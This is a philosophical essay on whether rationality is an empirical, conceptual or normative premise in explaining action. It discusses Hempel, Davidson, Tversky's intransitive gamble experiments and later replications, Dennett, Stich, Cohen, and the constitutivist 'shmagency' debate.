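For Hempel, the second line of the schema states a psychological fact about Louis. He treats rationality as a dispositional trait, rather like the brittleness of glass, except that it consists of many tendencies, which respond to Louis's own beliefs and ends rather than to external impacts. The trait can come and go, because a person who usually reasons well may fail to when he is tired or in pain. Hempel compares the rational agent to an ideal gas, which no real gas matches exactly but many approximate under the right conditions.

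One might object that "a rational agent does what is rational" is true by definition. Hempel answers this sort of worry with an analogy to magnets. A magnetised bar attracts iron filings to its ends, and one end attracts the north pole of a compass needle while the other repels it. We could define "magnetic" by either test, but it is an empirical discovery that a bar that passes the compass test also passes the filings test. If rationality also has several signs, it is an empirical question whether they occur together. The analogy would be more persuasive with a comparable pair of tests for rationality.

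The more serious difficulty is how we find out what people believe and want. If Henry believes that the streets are slushy, he will put on his galoshes only if he also wants to keep his feet dry. So we can use his behaviour to test a claim about his beliefs only together with a claim about his aims. When we infer a belief and an aim from what he did, we usually assume that he chose sensibly given both. If we always made this assumption, nothing Henry did could show that he was irrational, because we would instead revise our opinion of what he believed or wanted.

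Hempel sees the danger and denies that we always do this. He describes three ways we might keep our view of someone's beliefs and ends and still conclude that he acted irrationally. The person may overlook something he clearly believes, forget part of what he is trying to achieve, or make a logical mistake in working out what to do. Hurry, strain and fatigue make all of these more likely. Suppose Louis's papers showed that a week before the withdrawal he had read, and accepted, a report that the English army would go over to William without a fight. A historian could then reasonably say that Louis had overlooked something he believed, because her evidence for the belief would come from the papers and not from the decision she wanted to explain.

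This answers the charge that the premise can never be false. But Hempel's three failures are all oversights or miscalculations, and none involves a person who has both the end and the necessary means clearly in mind and does not intend the means. Someone who miscalculates can still be means-end coherent, like the driver on the wrong highway to Memphis. Finlay and Lee could therefore accept all three. Hempel gives good reason to think it is an empirical question whether people act well on everything they believe and want, but the narrower constraint of means-end coherence might still be a conceptual truth.

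The premise is hard to check even when the records are good. In 1870 the Prussian leader Otto von Bismarck shortened a telegram from his king so that it seemed to insult France, and published it to provoke a war. He explained in his memoirs that he expected it to act like a red rag on "the Gallic bull". Hempel asks whether Bismarck was "consciously rational", meaning rational relative to the beliefs and ends he took into account. The published accounts mention three options: publishing the edited text, publishing the original, or publishing nothing. But Bismarck must have considered other wordings, and perhaps also sending the news only to Prussian embassies. Hempel points out that if we infer that he thought these less promising because he chose none of them, we assume the rationality we are trying to establish.

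### Davidson: what wanting already includes

In *Hempel on Explaining Action*, Davidson (1976) argues that the second line adds little. Suppose Ada presses 7, 2, 9 and the cube root key on her calculator. She wants the cube root of 729 and believes that pressing these keys is a way to get it. Davidson holds that wanting something is, or entails, being disposed to do what one believes will get it. So saying that Ada wants the cube root already supplies a generalisation about her that links her belief to her action.

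Davidson agrees that some people are more rational than others and that everyone has bad moments. But people who lack the trait of rationality still act for reasons. Even "the looniest action has its reason", so the trait can't be a premise of every explanation by reasons. We also can't call someone's reasons bad until we know what they are, and by then we have explained the action without first deciding whether the person has the trait.

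Hempel could narrow the premise to require only that Dora be rational with respect to her desire for a ride on the fun wheel and her belief about how to get one, when she boards. Davidson doubts that anyone could test for this except by seeing whether she acts on the desire and the belief. If he is right, the supposed law that anyone who is rational in this respect will act merely states part of what we mean by "rational".

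Davidson guesses that the proportion of cases in which people act on their desires is "vanishingly small", and asks the reader to compare the number of actual adulteries with the number that the Bible says people commit in their hearts. If he is right, we can hardly ever predict an action from a desire and a belief. He thinks that they explain an action so well because they caused it in the right way. A man might want to break a pot and believe that stamping on the floor will do it. He stamps, the pot survives, a bystander swears at the noise, and the man spins round in anger and knocks the pot over. His desire and belief caused the breakage, but he broke the pot by accident.

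This matters in Louis's case because Trevelyan mentions Louis's annoyance with James as well as his calculation. All four lines of Hempel's schema could be true even if Louis had withdrawn purely out of spite. Trevelyan needs evidence that Louis acted on the calculation, and Louis's general rationality is only weak evidence that he did.

Davidson replies that being moved by reasons is part of having desires, in the sense that anyone with desires is *disposed* to act on them. This does not imply that people always or even mostly do so. His reply also concerns wanting rather than intending, and intending seems more closely linked to acting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, it appears to be knowable a priori that someone who intends to do something shortly, and does not change her mind, will at least try to do it. If so, explaining how Louis got from his wants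 to an intention depends more on an empirical premise about rationality than explaining how he got from the intention to an attempt.

Hempel had hoped that experiments could put the hypothesis of rationality on a firmer footing. He cited a study by Davidson, Patrick Suppes and Sidney Siegel in which people chose between small gambles, and their choices fitted the theory of expected utility quite well. Davidson himself became sceptical about what such experiments showed. If experimenters define preference strictly in terms of what people choose, he writes, the theory is testable and "palpably false". If they don't, they can explain away awkward results. For example, a subject who chooses between A and B, and later between B and C, may not have regarded B as the same option both times. How often the hypothesis fails then depends partly on how generously the experimenters describe the options.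 (Davidson's theory of interpretation, which holds that we must find people largely rational to ascribe attitudes to them at all, grew out of similar concerns.)

### Explaining people who reason badly

If Davidson is right that loony actions have reasons, it seems we can explain an action without making the agent look rational. Grüne-Yanoff (2008) defends this conclusion in *Action Explanations Are Not Inherently Normative*. He opposes the view, which he finds in Davidson, John McDowell and Daniel Dennett, that explaining an action by beliefs and desires requires presenting the agent as being as rational as possible. He offers three explanations that seem to succeed without presenting the agent this way.

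The first concerns an experiment by Peter Wason and Diana Shapiro. They laid out four cards showing A, B, 2 and 3, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The subjects had to say which cards to turn over to find out whether every card with an A has an even number on the back. The right answer is the A and the 3, since an A on the back of the 3 would refute the rule. Most people chose only the A. Grüne-Yanoff's explanation is that they infer "even" from "if A, then even" and "A", but fail to infer "not A" from "if A, then even" and "not even".

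His next example is a wishful thinker who believes that if p then q, very much wants q to be false, and concludes that p is false. A historian might explain Louis's confidence in the same way. Perhaps Louis believed that a quick settlement in England would ruin his plans, very much wanted to avoid that, and so concluded that there would not be one.

The last example comes from villages in southern Germany in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. In some regions most mothers breastfed, and in others many never did. The proportion who never breastfed differed by up to 30 per cent between neighbouring regions, and more infants died where fewer mothers breastfed. Mothers in those regions could have noticed that more babies survived elsewhere. Grüne-Yanoff, following the demographic study, attributes the pattern to mothers copying the women around them. One woman who moved to Bavaria from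 the north was condemned and threatened for breastfeeding, and giving in might have been rational. But such cases seem to have been rare, so social pressure does not explain the general pattern.

Grüne-Yanoff requires only intelligibility, not rationality. The explanation must show how the agent got from her attitudes to her intention by some general rule. The rule must also limit what she can infer, because a rule that fits every possible action can't explain any of them. This requirement applies to the person giving the explanation, whereas norms of rationality apply to the agent. Grüne-Yanoff also agrees with Hempel, against Dray, that Louis's belief that he should withdraw explains his withdrawal only if Louis tended to do what he thought he should.

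A defender of the opposing view could say that the card choosers are still being interpreted as rationally as their choices allow. Grüne-Yanoff replies that norms of rationality do not rank bad reasoning above worse. This is hard to accept for the card choosers, because someone who turns over only the A has surely reasoned better than someone who picks cards at random. The wishful thinker and the mothers are stronger examples, because the rules that explain their conduct are not incomplete versions of good ones.

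The examples refute a sweeping form of the conceptual answer, on which people act for reasons only if their reasoning is sound. They do not count against Finlay and Lee's claim about means-end coherence. The card choosers pick the cards they believe will test the rule. The mothers would be incoherent only if they believed that their babies' survival required them to intend to breastfeed, and the explanation does not ascribe that belief to them. The claim that an agent's preferences must be transitive is more open to challenge. Grüne-Yanoff points to work by Thomas Schwartz that derives choices systematically from intransitive preferences, which suggests that such preferences can explain what people do.

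The examples refute only the version of the constitutive answer on which agents *always* conform to rational standards. Three local failures are compatible with the claim that agents mostly conform, and the card experiment even depends on considerable competence, since the subjects had to understand the instructions and want to follow them. The examples are also compatible with agents being disposed to be rational, or merely subject to rational standards. They fit the empirical answer, because it took an experiment to find out how people choose the cards. They are also consistent with the normative answer, which allows for violations.

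Grüne-Yanoff himself keeps one constraint that looks conceptual. He holds that it is meaningless to ascribe to someone both the belief that something is so and the belief that it is not at the same time. On his view, a historian could explain the withdrawal by saying that Louis was wishful or careless, or that he followed the fashion among kings, but not by saying that he believed both that England would fall into civil war and that it would not. She would have to say that he had changed his mind, or that she had misread one of his letters.

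## Gamblers who choose in a circle: how much irrationality an agent can show

Cyclical preferences like those of the philosopher planning his Saturday are easy to describe, but it is hard to show that anyone reliably has them. By the late 1960s several researchers had tried, including Davidson and the economist Jacob Marschak, but none had found a statistically significant case. The psychologist Amos Tversky thought they were unlikely to find one without a theory of which options to offer. His *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) begins with a rule of choice that sounds sensible but can produce cyclical preferences.

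Suppose an employer cares much more about intelligence than about experience, but knows that test scores are imprecise. She picks the brighter of two candidates if their IQs differ by more than three points, and otherwise the more experienced one. Alice has an IQ of 118 and six years' experience, Ben has 120 and four years, and Carol has 122 and two years. The employer picks Alice over Ben and Ben over Carol, because the scores are close. But she picks Carol over Alice, because their scores differ by four points.

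### Five gambles

Tversky built five gambles to tempt people into using a rule like this. Each was a card showing a prize and a disc with a black sector. A player spun a pointer and won the prize if it stopped on black.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
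| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The expected value of a gamble is the chance of winning multiplied by the prize, which for gamble a is 7/24 × $5.00, or about $1.46. The cards gave the prize as a number but showed the chance only as a black sector, so nobody could calculate the expected value exactly. Neighbouring gambles, such as a and b, differ by an obvious 25 cents in prize but only 15 degrees in sector size. Gambles a and e differ by a dollar and 60 degrees, and e is worth 38 cents more on average. Someone who ignores small differences in sector size but not large ones will choose a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e for the bigger prize, and then e over a for the better odds.

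Tversky first tested 18 Harvard undergraduates on the four neighbouring pairs and on the pair a and e, three times each. Eight preferred the gamble with the bigger prize in at least three of the neighbouring pairs and also preferred e to a. He invited only these eight back for five weekly sessions, over which each chose 20 times between the gambles in every possible pair. Other gambles were mixed in to make earlier choices hard to remember. The students knew they would play one of their chosen gambles for real money at the end of each session.

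Tversky counted a student as preferring whichever gamble he chose more than half the time. By this standard, six of the eight students had cyclical preferences, and five of the six cycles were significant on Tversky's statistical test. Student 1 chose a over b 15 times out of 20, b over c 17 times, c over d 16 times and d over e 17 times, but he chose a over e only 3 times. Student 3 chose c over d 19 times and d over e all 20 times, but he chose e over a 15 times.

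One student explained afterwards that he chose the higher payoff when the odds were close and the higher probability when they were far apart. When asked whether this might make his choices intransitive, he said he didn't think so but wasn't sure. In a second experiment students chose between college applicants, and some again chose in a circle. When one of them was shown his record, he said "I must have made a mistake somewhere." But when Tversky explained the rule that leads to such cycles, the same student called it "a reasonable way to make choices".

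Tversky doubted that the behaviour was irrational. Ignoring small differences saves effort and usually gives a good answer, unless someone arranges the options to exploit the habit, as he had done. A trader might also exploit it by charging for each swap around the circle. Tversky thought the habit was common outside the laboratory too. For example, a man buying a car for $2,089 agrees to power steering, then a radio, then power brakes, because each adds little to the price. He ends up with a $2,593 car and realises that he would rather have the plain one.

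### How many people really choose in a circle?

Since Tversky had selected his students, the experiment could show only that some people choose in circles, not how many. Even these students may never have had a cyclical preference at any one time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine a doctoral student who keeps offering his adviser a choice between two meeting places. She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two times in three. This would count as a cycle by Tversky's standard. But she always picks the place nearest to where she has just been teaching, and she teaches in a different building on each of her three teaching days. Her ranking is transitive on each day, and the cycle appears only when her choices from all three days are combined.

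This excuse has limits. If the adviser ranks A above B on 70 per cent of days and B above C on 60 per cent, she must do both on at least 30 per cent of days. On those days she also ranks A above C, so she must choose A over C at least 30 per cent of the time. In general, the share of choices of A over C must be at least the share of A over B plus the share of B over C, minus one. Student 1 chose a over c 70 per cent of the time and c over e 60 per cent, but a over e only 15 per cent. He would have reached the minimum with three more such choices out of 20, though, and Regenwetter and colleagues calculate that someone with changing but transitive rankings could easily fall short by chance. Of the eight students, only Student 3 clearly broke the limits, and one other was borderline.

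They then repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not preselected, using Tversky's gambles with prizes raised for inflation and two further sets of gambles. Only one student broke the limits to a statistically significant degree, in two of the three sets. With 54 tests at the usual significance threshold, two or three false positives would be unsurprising.

The explanation works well for the adviser because we know what changes from day to day. Nobody has identified anything similar for the gamblers. The model allows a student to re-rank the five gambles at every choice, for any reason or none, so it keeps preferences transitive by no longer requiring them to be stable. Other experiments have found preferences that are transitive but not stable. In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025), 69 of 76 people compared ways of dividing a budget without ever choosing in a circle,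 but only 26 kept the same order of preference when the researchers transformed the options.

Another approach is to estimate how often people misreport their preferences. In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) gave hundreds of people the same choices twice. If a person misreports a preference with probability *e*, her two answers will differ with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). So if 32 per cent of people change their answers, the error rate is 20 per cent. A real cycle should appear both times, which an accidental one will seldom do. Of 417 students choosing among a, c and e with the odds written as numbers, 220 ranked the gambles both times by their chance of winning. Only five repeated the cycle Tversky had predicted, and five repeated the opposite one. After correcting for error, they estimate that about 5 per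 cent of these students had cyclical preferences, as did about 1 per cent of a second group who saw prizes 100 times as large. The estimate was about 6 per cent for people who saw only pie charts, as Tversky's students had.

They suggest that some people see two similar slices as equal. If so, such a person may always prefer better odds to worse, and the bigger prize when the odds are the same, yet still choose in a circle because he misjudges the odds. His mistake would then be about the discs, not in how his preferences fit together.

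More recent analyses are more favourable to Tversky. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, combined his data with four replications, for a total of 116 people. Models with cyclical preferences had strong support for 35 per cent of them by Tversky's majority standard, and for 23 per cent by the stricter standard that allows for changing rankings. The total includes 26 people whom two of the studies had screened out and whose detailed choices are not available. The share among those actually analysed is therefore higher, though some of them had been selected for choosing in circles. These figures differ from Birnbaum's partly because he counts people who repeat one particular cycle, usually when the odds are shown as numbers, while Ranyard and colleagues look for the best account of a person's many choices among all five gambles.

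The speed of people's choices also suggests that many cycles aren't slips. People tend to choose more slowly, and make more slips, when they are nearly indifferent, so cycles caused by slips should usually include at least one slow choice. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, found that 54 per cent of the cycles in one dataset and 90 per cent in another contained only fast choices. Random error is therefore a poor explanation of many of those cycles, although this evidence isn't wholly independent, because the second dataset is also one of the four replications.

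Other gambles may produce cycles more often. Consider three lotteries with equally likely prizes, where X pays £15, £15 or £3, Y always pays £10, and Z pays £27, £5 or £5. If the prizes are compared in the order listed, X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each two times in three. Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries on this principle and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern. But Birnbaum (2023), in *Dominance and transitivity*, tested similar lotteries on 220 people, asking each question four times, and found that only about 3 per cent had cyclical preferences after correcting for error.

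So slips and changes of mind can explain most of the cycles that unselected people produce, but probably not all the cycles in the replications. Even a small minority of people with cyclical preferences is enough to be a problem for the conceptual answer as applied to transitivity. If no agent can have such preferences, then Student 3 either kept changing his mind in a remarkably orderly way or did not prefer any of the gambles to any other.

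### What an interpreter has to assume

Davidson's philosophical work offers a reason to take the second possibility seriously. When Student 3 points to a card, we assume he has understood the question, believes that black wins, and wants the money. If he thought white won, or wanted to lose to annoy the experimenter, the same gesture would reveal a different preference. We could ask him, but his answer would help only if we knew what his words meant.

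In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Davidson asks how someone could work out from scratch what a speaker means and believes. An interpreter who knows no German hears Kurt say "Es regnet" whenever it is raining nearby. She can see that Kurt thinks the sentence is true, but he thinks so partly because of what it means and partly because of what he believes about the weather, and she knows neither. To get any further, she has to assume that Kurt is mostly right about obvious things, and so that the sentence means that it is raining. Once she understands enough of his language, she can discover that he is wrong about something. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity, and Davidson thinks an interpreter has to make it.

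Choices present a similar problem, since a student's choice of gamble, like Henry's decision to wear galoshes, depends on both his beliefs and his desires. The philosopher Frank Ramsey found a way to separate the two in the 1920s:

1. Find an event that the student treats as being as likely as not. Suppose he prefers $5 to $4, but does not mind whether he gets $5 if the event happens and $4 if it doesn't, or the other way round. Then he must think that the event has an even chance.
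2. Use gambles on this event to measure how much he values other outcomes.
3. Use these values to work out how likely he thinks other events are.

Each step assumes that the student's preferences fit together. If they go in a circle, the method produces no consistent set of values. Davidson later combined Ramsey's method with his own, so that the interpreter works out beliefs, desires and meanings together from which sentences a person would prefer to be true. On this view, we must assume a good deal of coherence to discover what someone believes and wants, so we can't discover these first and then check whether he is coherent.

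Davidson compares this with measuring length. If one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, then the first is longer than the third. In *Mental Events* (1970), he argues that we could hardly make sense of length if this failed. Suppose we measured three rods and found the first longer than the second, the second longer than the third, and the third longer than the first. We would conclude that a rod had expanded or that we had measured badly, not that the rods' lengths really formed a circle. Similarly, Davidson does not think we can say clearly what would convince us that someone preferred a to b, b to c and c to a, all at the same time.

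Tversky's results somewhat weaken the comparison, because psychologists have theories of people with circular preferences, whereas physicists have no theory of rods with circular lengths. The usual theory gives each option a number, which is impossible when preferences form a cycle. But a theorist can instead give a number to each *pair* of options, representing how strongly a person prefers one to the other. In Tversky's version, the person compares two gambles first on prize and then on odds, decides how much each difference matters, and adds up the results. If small differences in odds count for disproportionately little, the preferences can go in a circle. Theories of this kind describe cycles and predict where they will occur.

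Davidson could reply that these theories assume the agent is rational in almost every other way. Student 3 preferred more money to less and better odds to worse, and understood the instructions for five weeks. We can describe one odd pattern in his preferences because so much else about him makes sense. This is what Davidson means when he says that we can ascribe preferences only "against a background of coherent attitudes". The claim is weaker than his comparison with length suggests, since we would never accept that three rods were each longer than the next in a circle, however many other rods could be consistently ordered by length.

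Davidson needs the weaker claim because he thinks people really are irrational at times. *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (1982) adapts Freud's story of a man who trips over a branch in a park and throws it into a hedge. On the way home, the man worries that the branch may be sticking out and could hurt someone. He decides that, all things considered, going back is not worth the trouble, but he goes back anyway. His desire to remove the danger explains why he went. He was irrational because that desire also caused him to ignore his own judgment about what was best, without being a reason to ignore it. Davidson allows for this by dividing the mind into parts, each fairly coherent, so that an attitude in one part can influence an attitude in another without being a reason for it. He calls irrationality "a failure within the house of reason". The man's return conflicts with his other attitudes only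 if he accepts that he should do what he thinks best.

For Davidson, rationality is constitutive of having attitudes in the sense that anyone who has them mostly conforms to its standards. He does not claim that people always conform, or that there is any particular standard they can never break.

### Rational, or just like us?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett bases a similar view on prediction rather than translation. When you play chess against a computer, you could try to predict its moves from its circuits or from how its programmers designed it, but it is usually much easier to assume that it wants to win, knows the rules and the position, and will make a good move. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he argues that to treat something as having beliefs and desires is to treat it as rational. We work out what it ought to believe and desire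 in its situation, then predict that it will act as it should given those beliefs and desires.

Dennett illustrates what happens when the prediction fails with a boy who sells lemonade at 12 cents a glass. A customer gives him a quarter, and he hands back 11 cents instead of 13. He may think that 25 minus 12 is 11, that the lemonade costs 14 cents, or that he has handed over 13 cents. Each belief would make sense of the wrong change, but each would also lead us to expect other behaviour that may not occur. Dennett thinks there may be no fact about exactly which mistaken belief the boy has. To explain the slip, we may have to stop talking about beliefs and look at how his brain does sums.

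Stephen Stich finds this hard to accept. He thinks we understand the boy perfectly well because we have all made similar mistakes. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (1981) and later work, Stich argues that when we say what someone believes, we compare him with ourselves and not with an ideal reasoner. To say that the boy believes he owes 11 cents is roughly to say that he is in the kind of state that would lead us to say "I owe 11 cents". So we can easily make sense of people who reason badly in the ways we do, such as a gambler who wrongly thinks that black is more likely after five reds.

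Stich agrees that beliefs can't exist without any background. He describes Mrs T, an elderly woman who has gradually lost her memory. Asked what happened to President McKinley, she says that he was assassinated, but she can't say whether he is dead or what an assassination is. It no longer seems right to say that she believes McKinley was assassinated. We no longer know what to say about her because so many of the connections that her belief would have in us are missing, not because she has drawn a bad inference.

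Tversky's students do not settle the dispute between Dennett and Stich. We understand someone who ignores thin slices because we would be tempted to ignore them too, but ignoring them is also a fairly sensible way to save effort. A better test would be a way of thinking that nearly everyone shares and that has no justification, and the gambler's expectation about black comes close. Stich seems right that we understand this expectation without finding it rational. A defender of Dennett could answer that we understand it only by seeing that the gambler would be right to expect black if the wheel kept its results even. But this explains his expectation as the reasonable result of a mistaken belief, and people often keep the expectation while denying the belief.

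Stich's view also has the awkward consequence that a creature could have beliefs by one community's standards and lack them by another's, since the view makes having beliefs a matter of being like us, whoever "we" are. In *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), Stich accepts this and concludes that the limit on how irrational a believer can be is not very interesting, because it would limit whom we can comfortably describe rather than what minds can be like.

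### How little is enough

Even if ascribing attitudes requires rationality, it can't require perfect rationality. Christopher Cherniak gives a reason in *Minimal Rationality* (1986). Suppose someone has 138 unrelated beliefs and checks them for consistency by going through every combination of true and false, of which there are 2¹³⁸, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. Even if she checked each one in the time light takes to cross a proton, she would need more than 20 billion years. Real people have far more than 138 beliefs, so nobody could have beliefs if that required keeping all of them consistent.

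Cherniak requires an agent to do some, but not necessarily all, of the things that are appropriate given its beliefs and desires. It must also draw some of the obvious inferences and remove some of the inconsistencies. Someone who never drew any conclusion from what he supposedly believed, or never acted on what he supposedly wanted, would not have those beliefs and desires. But no particular inference is compulsory, so a person who misses one obvious conclusion is still a believer.

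Ralph Wedgwood thinks the minimum rationality an agent must have lies in its dispositions. In *The Normativity of the Intentional* (2009), he argues that we can't fully explain what beliefs, intentions and other such attitudes are without mentioning how it is rational to form and revise them. For instance, part of understanding the word "if" is being disposed to accept "the streets are wet" on coming to accept both "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the streets are wet". Wedgwood thinks that having the attitudes consists in having such dispositions, whether or not anyone is trying to interpret them, whereas Davidson's claim is about what interpreters have to assume.

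One obvious objection is that this ignores how irrational people are. Wedgwood answers that thinkers need only some rational dispositions, concerning some basic requirements. Like the fragility of the glass packed in straw, these dispositions need not always show. A person may be disposed to reason well about "if" and still reason badly when she is tired, when the problem is complicated, or when some less rational disposition interferes. So the constitutive claim, that thinkers are subject to rational standards and disposed to meet some of them, is compatible with a good deal of irrationality.

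This answer easily accounts for the students' choices. They can be disposed both to keep their preferences in order and to ignore thin slices, and the second disposition overrides the first when the gambles are close together. But the answer may be too easy, because unless we can say what counts as interference, we could credit almost anyone with a rational disposition that something always happens to block.

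### Could an experiment show that people are irrational?

In 1981 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that no experiment could show that ordinary people are fundamentally irrational. His paper, *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?*, was a response to psychologists who had reported many systematic errors in reasoning. Cohen borrowed a distinction from linguistics between competence and performance. A competent speaker of English knows its grammar but still produces ungrammatical sentences when he is tired or interrupted. To discover the grammar, linguists consult speakers' considered judgements about which sentences are acceptable. Cohen thought that we discover the standards of good reasoning in much the same way:

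1. A theory of how people *ought* to reason has to rest on ordinary people's intuitions about which inferences are acceptable, made as consistent with each other as possible.
2. A theory of people's reasoning *competence* has to rest on the same intuitions.
3. So people's competence can't fall short of the standard.

Apparent irrationality must therefore come from a slip in performance, a lack of education, or the experimenter's mistake about the correct answer.

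Some of what Tversky's students said fits Cohen's view. The great majority agreed that people should be transitive, and Tversky mentions evidence that people who see their own cycles tend to revise them. Cohen could say that the students already had the right standard and failed to apply it. The student who called the cycle-producing rule reasonable is harder for Cohen to explain. If he approves of both transitivity and a rule that violates it, his intuitions don't yet amount to a standard, and he will have to give something up. Cohen needs the result of this revision to describe a competence the student already had, but the student may have only just acquired it.

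Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett dispute the first step. People who believe that black is due after a run of reds may go on believing it after careful reflection, and may even accept it as a general principle. If so, the gambler's fallacy would be a correct way for them to reason by Cohen's method. It seems better to say that they are still wrong after thinking it over. Cohen could reply that nobody would keep the principle after seeing all its consequences, but that is a prediction about people that an experiment might refute.

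A further reply is that theories of good reasoning start from intuitions but can go on to correct them. Mathematicians and logicians have corrected common intuitions about probability and infinity, and most people can't follow the corrections, let alone claim to have known them all along. Grammar is different, because English speakers as a group can't be wrong about English grammar. If the standards of reasoning can go beyond what most people would accept on reflection, people's competence can fall short of those standards, and psychologists can find out whether it does.

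Even if Cohen were right, he would not have shown that agents must behave coherently, because people with perfect competence could still constantly make performance errors. His argument would answer the charge that the students are deeply irrational, but it would give us no reason to expect them to choose transitively.

### Can anyone measure "largely coherent"?

Davidson, Dennett and Cherniak all hold that an agent can be somewhat incoherent but not completely so. A critic may wonder whether this claim rules anything out. Counting failures, the obvious way to make the claim precise, is a poor guide even for a requirement as simple as transitivity.

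Regenwetter and colleagues compare two people's preferences over 102 objects, numbered 0 to 101. Both people always prefer the object with the higher number, with one exception each. The first prefers 0 to 2, which creates a single cycle (2 over 1, 1 over 0, 0 over 2). The second prefers 0 to 101, which creates 100 three-object cycles, one for each object in between. Changing one choice would make either person's preferences transitive, so the two are equally coherent by that measure, but by the number of cycles the second is a hundred times less coherent.

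A threshold such as "most of an agent's preferences are transitive" would also be far too easy to meet. Someone who chooses between three options by tossing a coin for each pair will avoid a cycle three times out of four. And as Tversky points out, when there are many options, even the most intransitive possible set of choices contains cycles in only about a quarter of the groups of three, so every agent would meet the threshold.

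Suppose a student always takes the bigger prize when two of Tversky's five gambles are one or two steps apart, and always takes the better odds when they are three or four steps apart. His choices then form cycles in five of the ten possible groups of three gambles, which is the maximum. A student who tossed a coin would produce two and a half cycles on average. Yet the first student is much easier to understand. We know what he wants, what he notices and what he will choose next, whereas the coin-tosser's choices give us no evidence of which gambles he prefers. So we can ascribe preferences more confidently to the first student, even though his choices are less coherent as measured by the number of cycles.

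A defender of Davidson can say that this is the wrong measure, because the first student responds to money and odds in a steady way and his cycles come from how he combines them. That is plausible, but it replaces transitivity with something like a requirement to respond to reasons in a regular way, and it is not clear that every regular way counts as coherent. Grüne-Yanoff would say that intelligibility is all we need here. Experiments like Tversky's can't refute Davidson's general claim, because the experimenter has to assume that her subjects understand the question and want the prizes before she can learn anything from their choices. But this is not evidence that the claim is true. To refute it, someone would have to describe a creature that makes almost no sense and still convince us that it has particular beliefs and desires.

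Claims about particular constraints are easier to test. Worsnip's account of incoherence implies that people will find it hard to keep a cycle of preferences once they are fully aware of having it. Suppose an experimenter showed Student 3 his record, checked that he understood it, and asked him to choose again. If he changed one of his preferences, that would be some evidence for Worsnip, but not conclusive, since he might only want to look sensible. Suppose instead he said that he saw the circle, really did prefer a to b, b to c, c to d, d to e and e to a, and would choose the same way next week. If he then did so for money, it would be hard to maintain that such preferences are impossible.

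## Someone who does not care to be an agent: where the authority of rationality comes from

Suppose Davidson is right that nobody can have preferences without a good deal of coherence. A gambler who chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A could still ask why he should put his preferences in order. Knowing that a sonnet has fourteen lines doesn't give a poet a reason to write one. Similarly, facts about what it takes to be an agent might not give anyone a reason to have coherent preferences.

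Constitutivists try to derive the authority of rational norms, and sometimes of moral ones, from the nature of agency. When we ask why we should follow a norm, the answer usually appeals to some further norm. Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, explains that constitutivists hope to end these questions with a norm that governs anyone who acts at all. They need not claim that agents always conform to it. Silverstein holds that being an agent involves being subject to the norm's authority, while Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, holds that someone who systematically failed to be guided by it would no longer be an agent.

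### The shmagent

David Enoch's *Agency, shmagency* (2006) introduces a character who accepts the constitutivist's account of agency and shrugs. He is content to be a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but lacks the feature that puts agents under the norm. If what he does is not really action, he is happy to call it "shmaction". The argument behind this character compares agency with a game:

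1. The rules and aim of chess determine which move is correct in chess.
2. They do not determine what a player has reason to do. If the building is about to collapse, advancing the rook may be the correct move, but the player should leave.
3. So the standards of chess give someone reasons only if she has a reason to play chess, and that reason has to come from outside chess.
4. Agency is like chess in this respect. Its standards give someone reasons only if he has a reason to be an agent, and they can't supply that reason themselves.
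5. So the authority of rational norms can't ultimately come from the nature of agency.

Enoch can accept any theory of what agency involves. He can also accept that people ought to be rational, since the authority of rationality might come from something other than agency.

It is easier to imagine a shmagent who rejects transitivity than one who rejects means-end coherence. Tversky's Student 3 is almost an example of the first. He could agree that "agents" never have circular preferences, say he doesn't care to be one, and go on choosing gambles and collecting his winnings. The second would have to say that he is happy to intend results and ignore the means. But he presumably says this to make a point, and chooses his words because he thinks they will make it, so he is not ignoring the means.

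### Asking from inside

Ferrero replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, it has the widest jurisdiction of any activity. Anyone who plays chess, gives it up, or wonders whether to play is exercising agency. Second, agency is closed under reflection. A chess player can stop playing to consider whether chess is worth playing, but nobody can consider whether to be an agent without exercising agency, because weighing reasons for and against doing something is part of what agents do.

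So if the shmagent is asking for a reason, he is already engaged in agency. If he isn't asking for one, his words are no more of a challenge than a parrot's would be. Ferrero allows that people can leave agency, by falling asleep or by suicide. But someone who contemplates suicide is still looking for a good enough reason, and if she decides on it, she still has to take the means to carry it out.

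Enoch anticipates this reply and imagines someone who can't leave the game but plays it "half-heartedly, indeed under protest". Ferrero answers that half-hearted chess is possible because one can pretend to play. Someone with a gun to her head might make only legal moves, and even good ones, without trying to win. But pretending is itself an intentional action, so a person who pretended to be an agent would be one.

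This seems right about pretending, but the protester may not be pretending. He may admit that he acts, and even that he can't help it, and ask why he should care about doing it well. Suppose people could not think without humming. Anyone who asked whether she should hum would be humming as she asked, but that would not tell her whether humming was worthwhile. Enoch (2011) made this the main rejoinder in *Shmagency revisited*, arguing that the inescapability of agency does not show that agency matters. Silverstein adds that inescapability usually makes normative questions seem out of place. It is pointless to ask a man who has fallen off a cliff whether he ought to be falling. *Constitutivism and Inescapability: A Diagnosis* traces the dispute to two conflicting intuitions. We feel that a norm must have authority if even a sceptic can't ignore it, but also that "ought implies need not". The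 paper concludes that inescapability neither guarantees authority nor rules it out.

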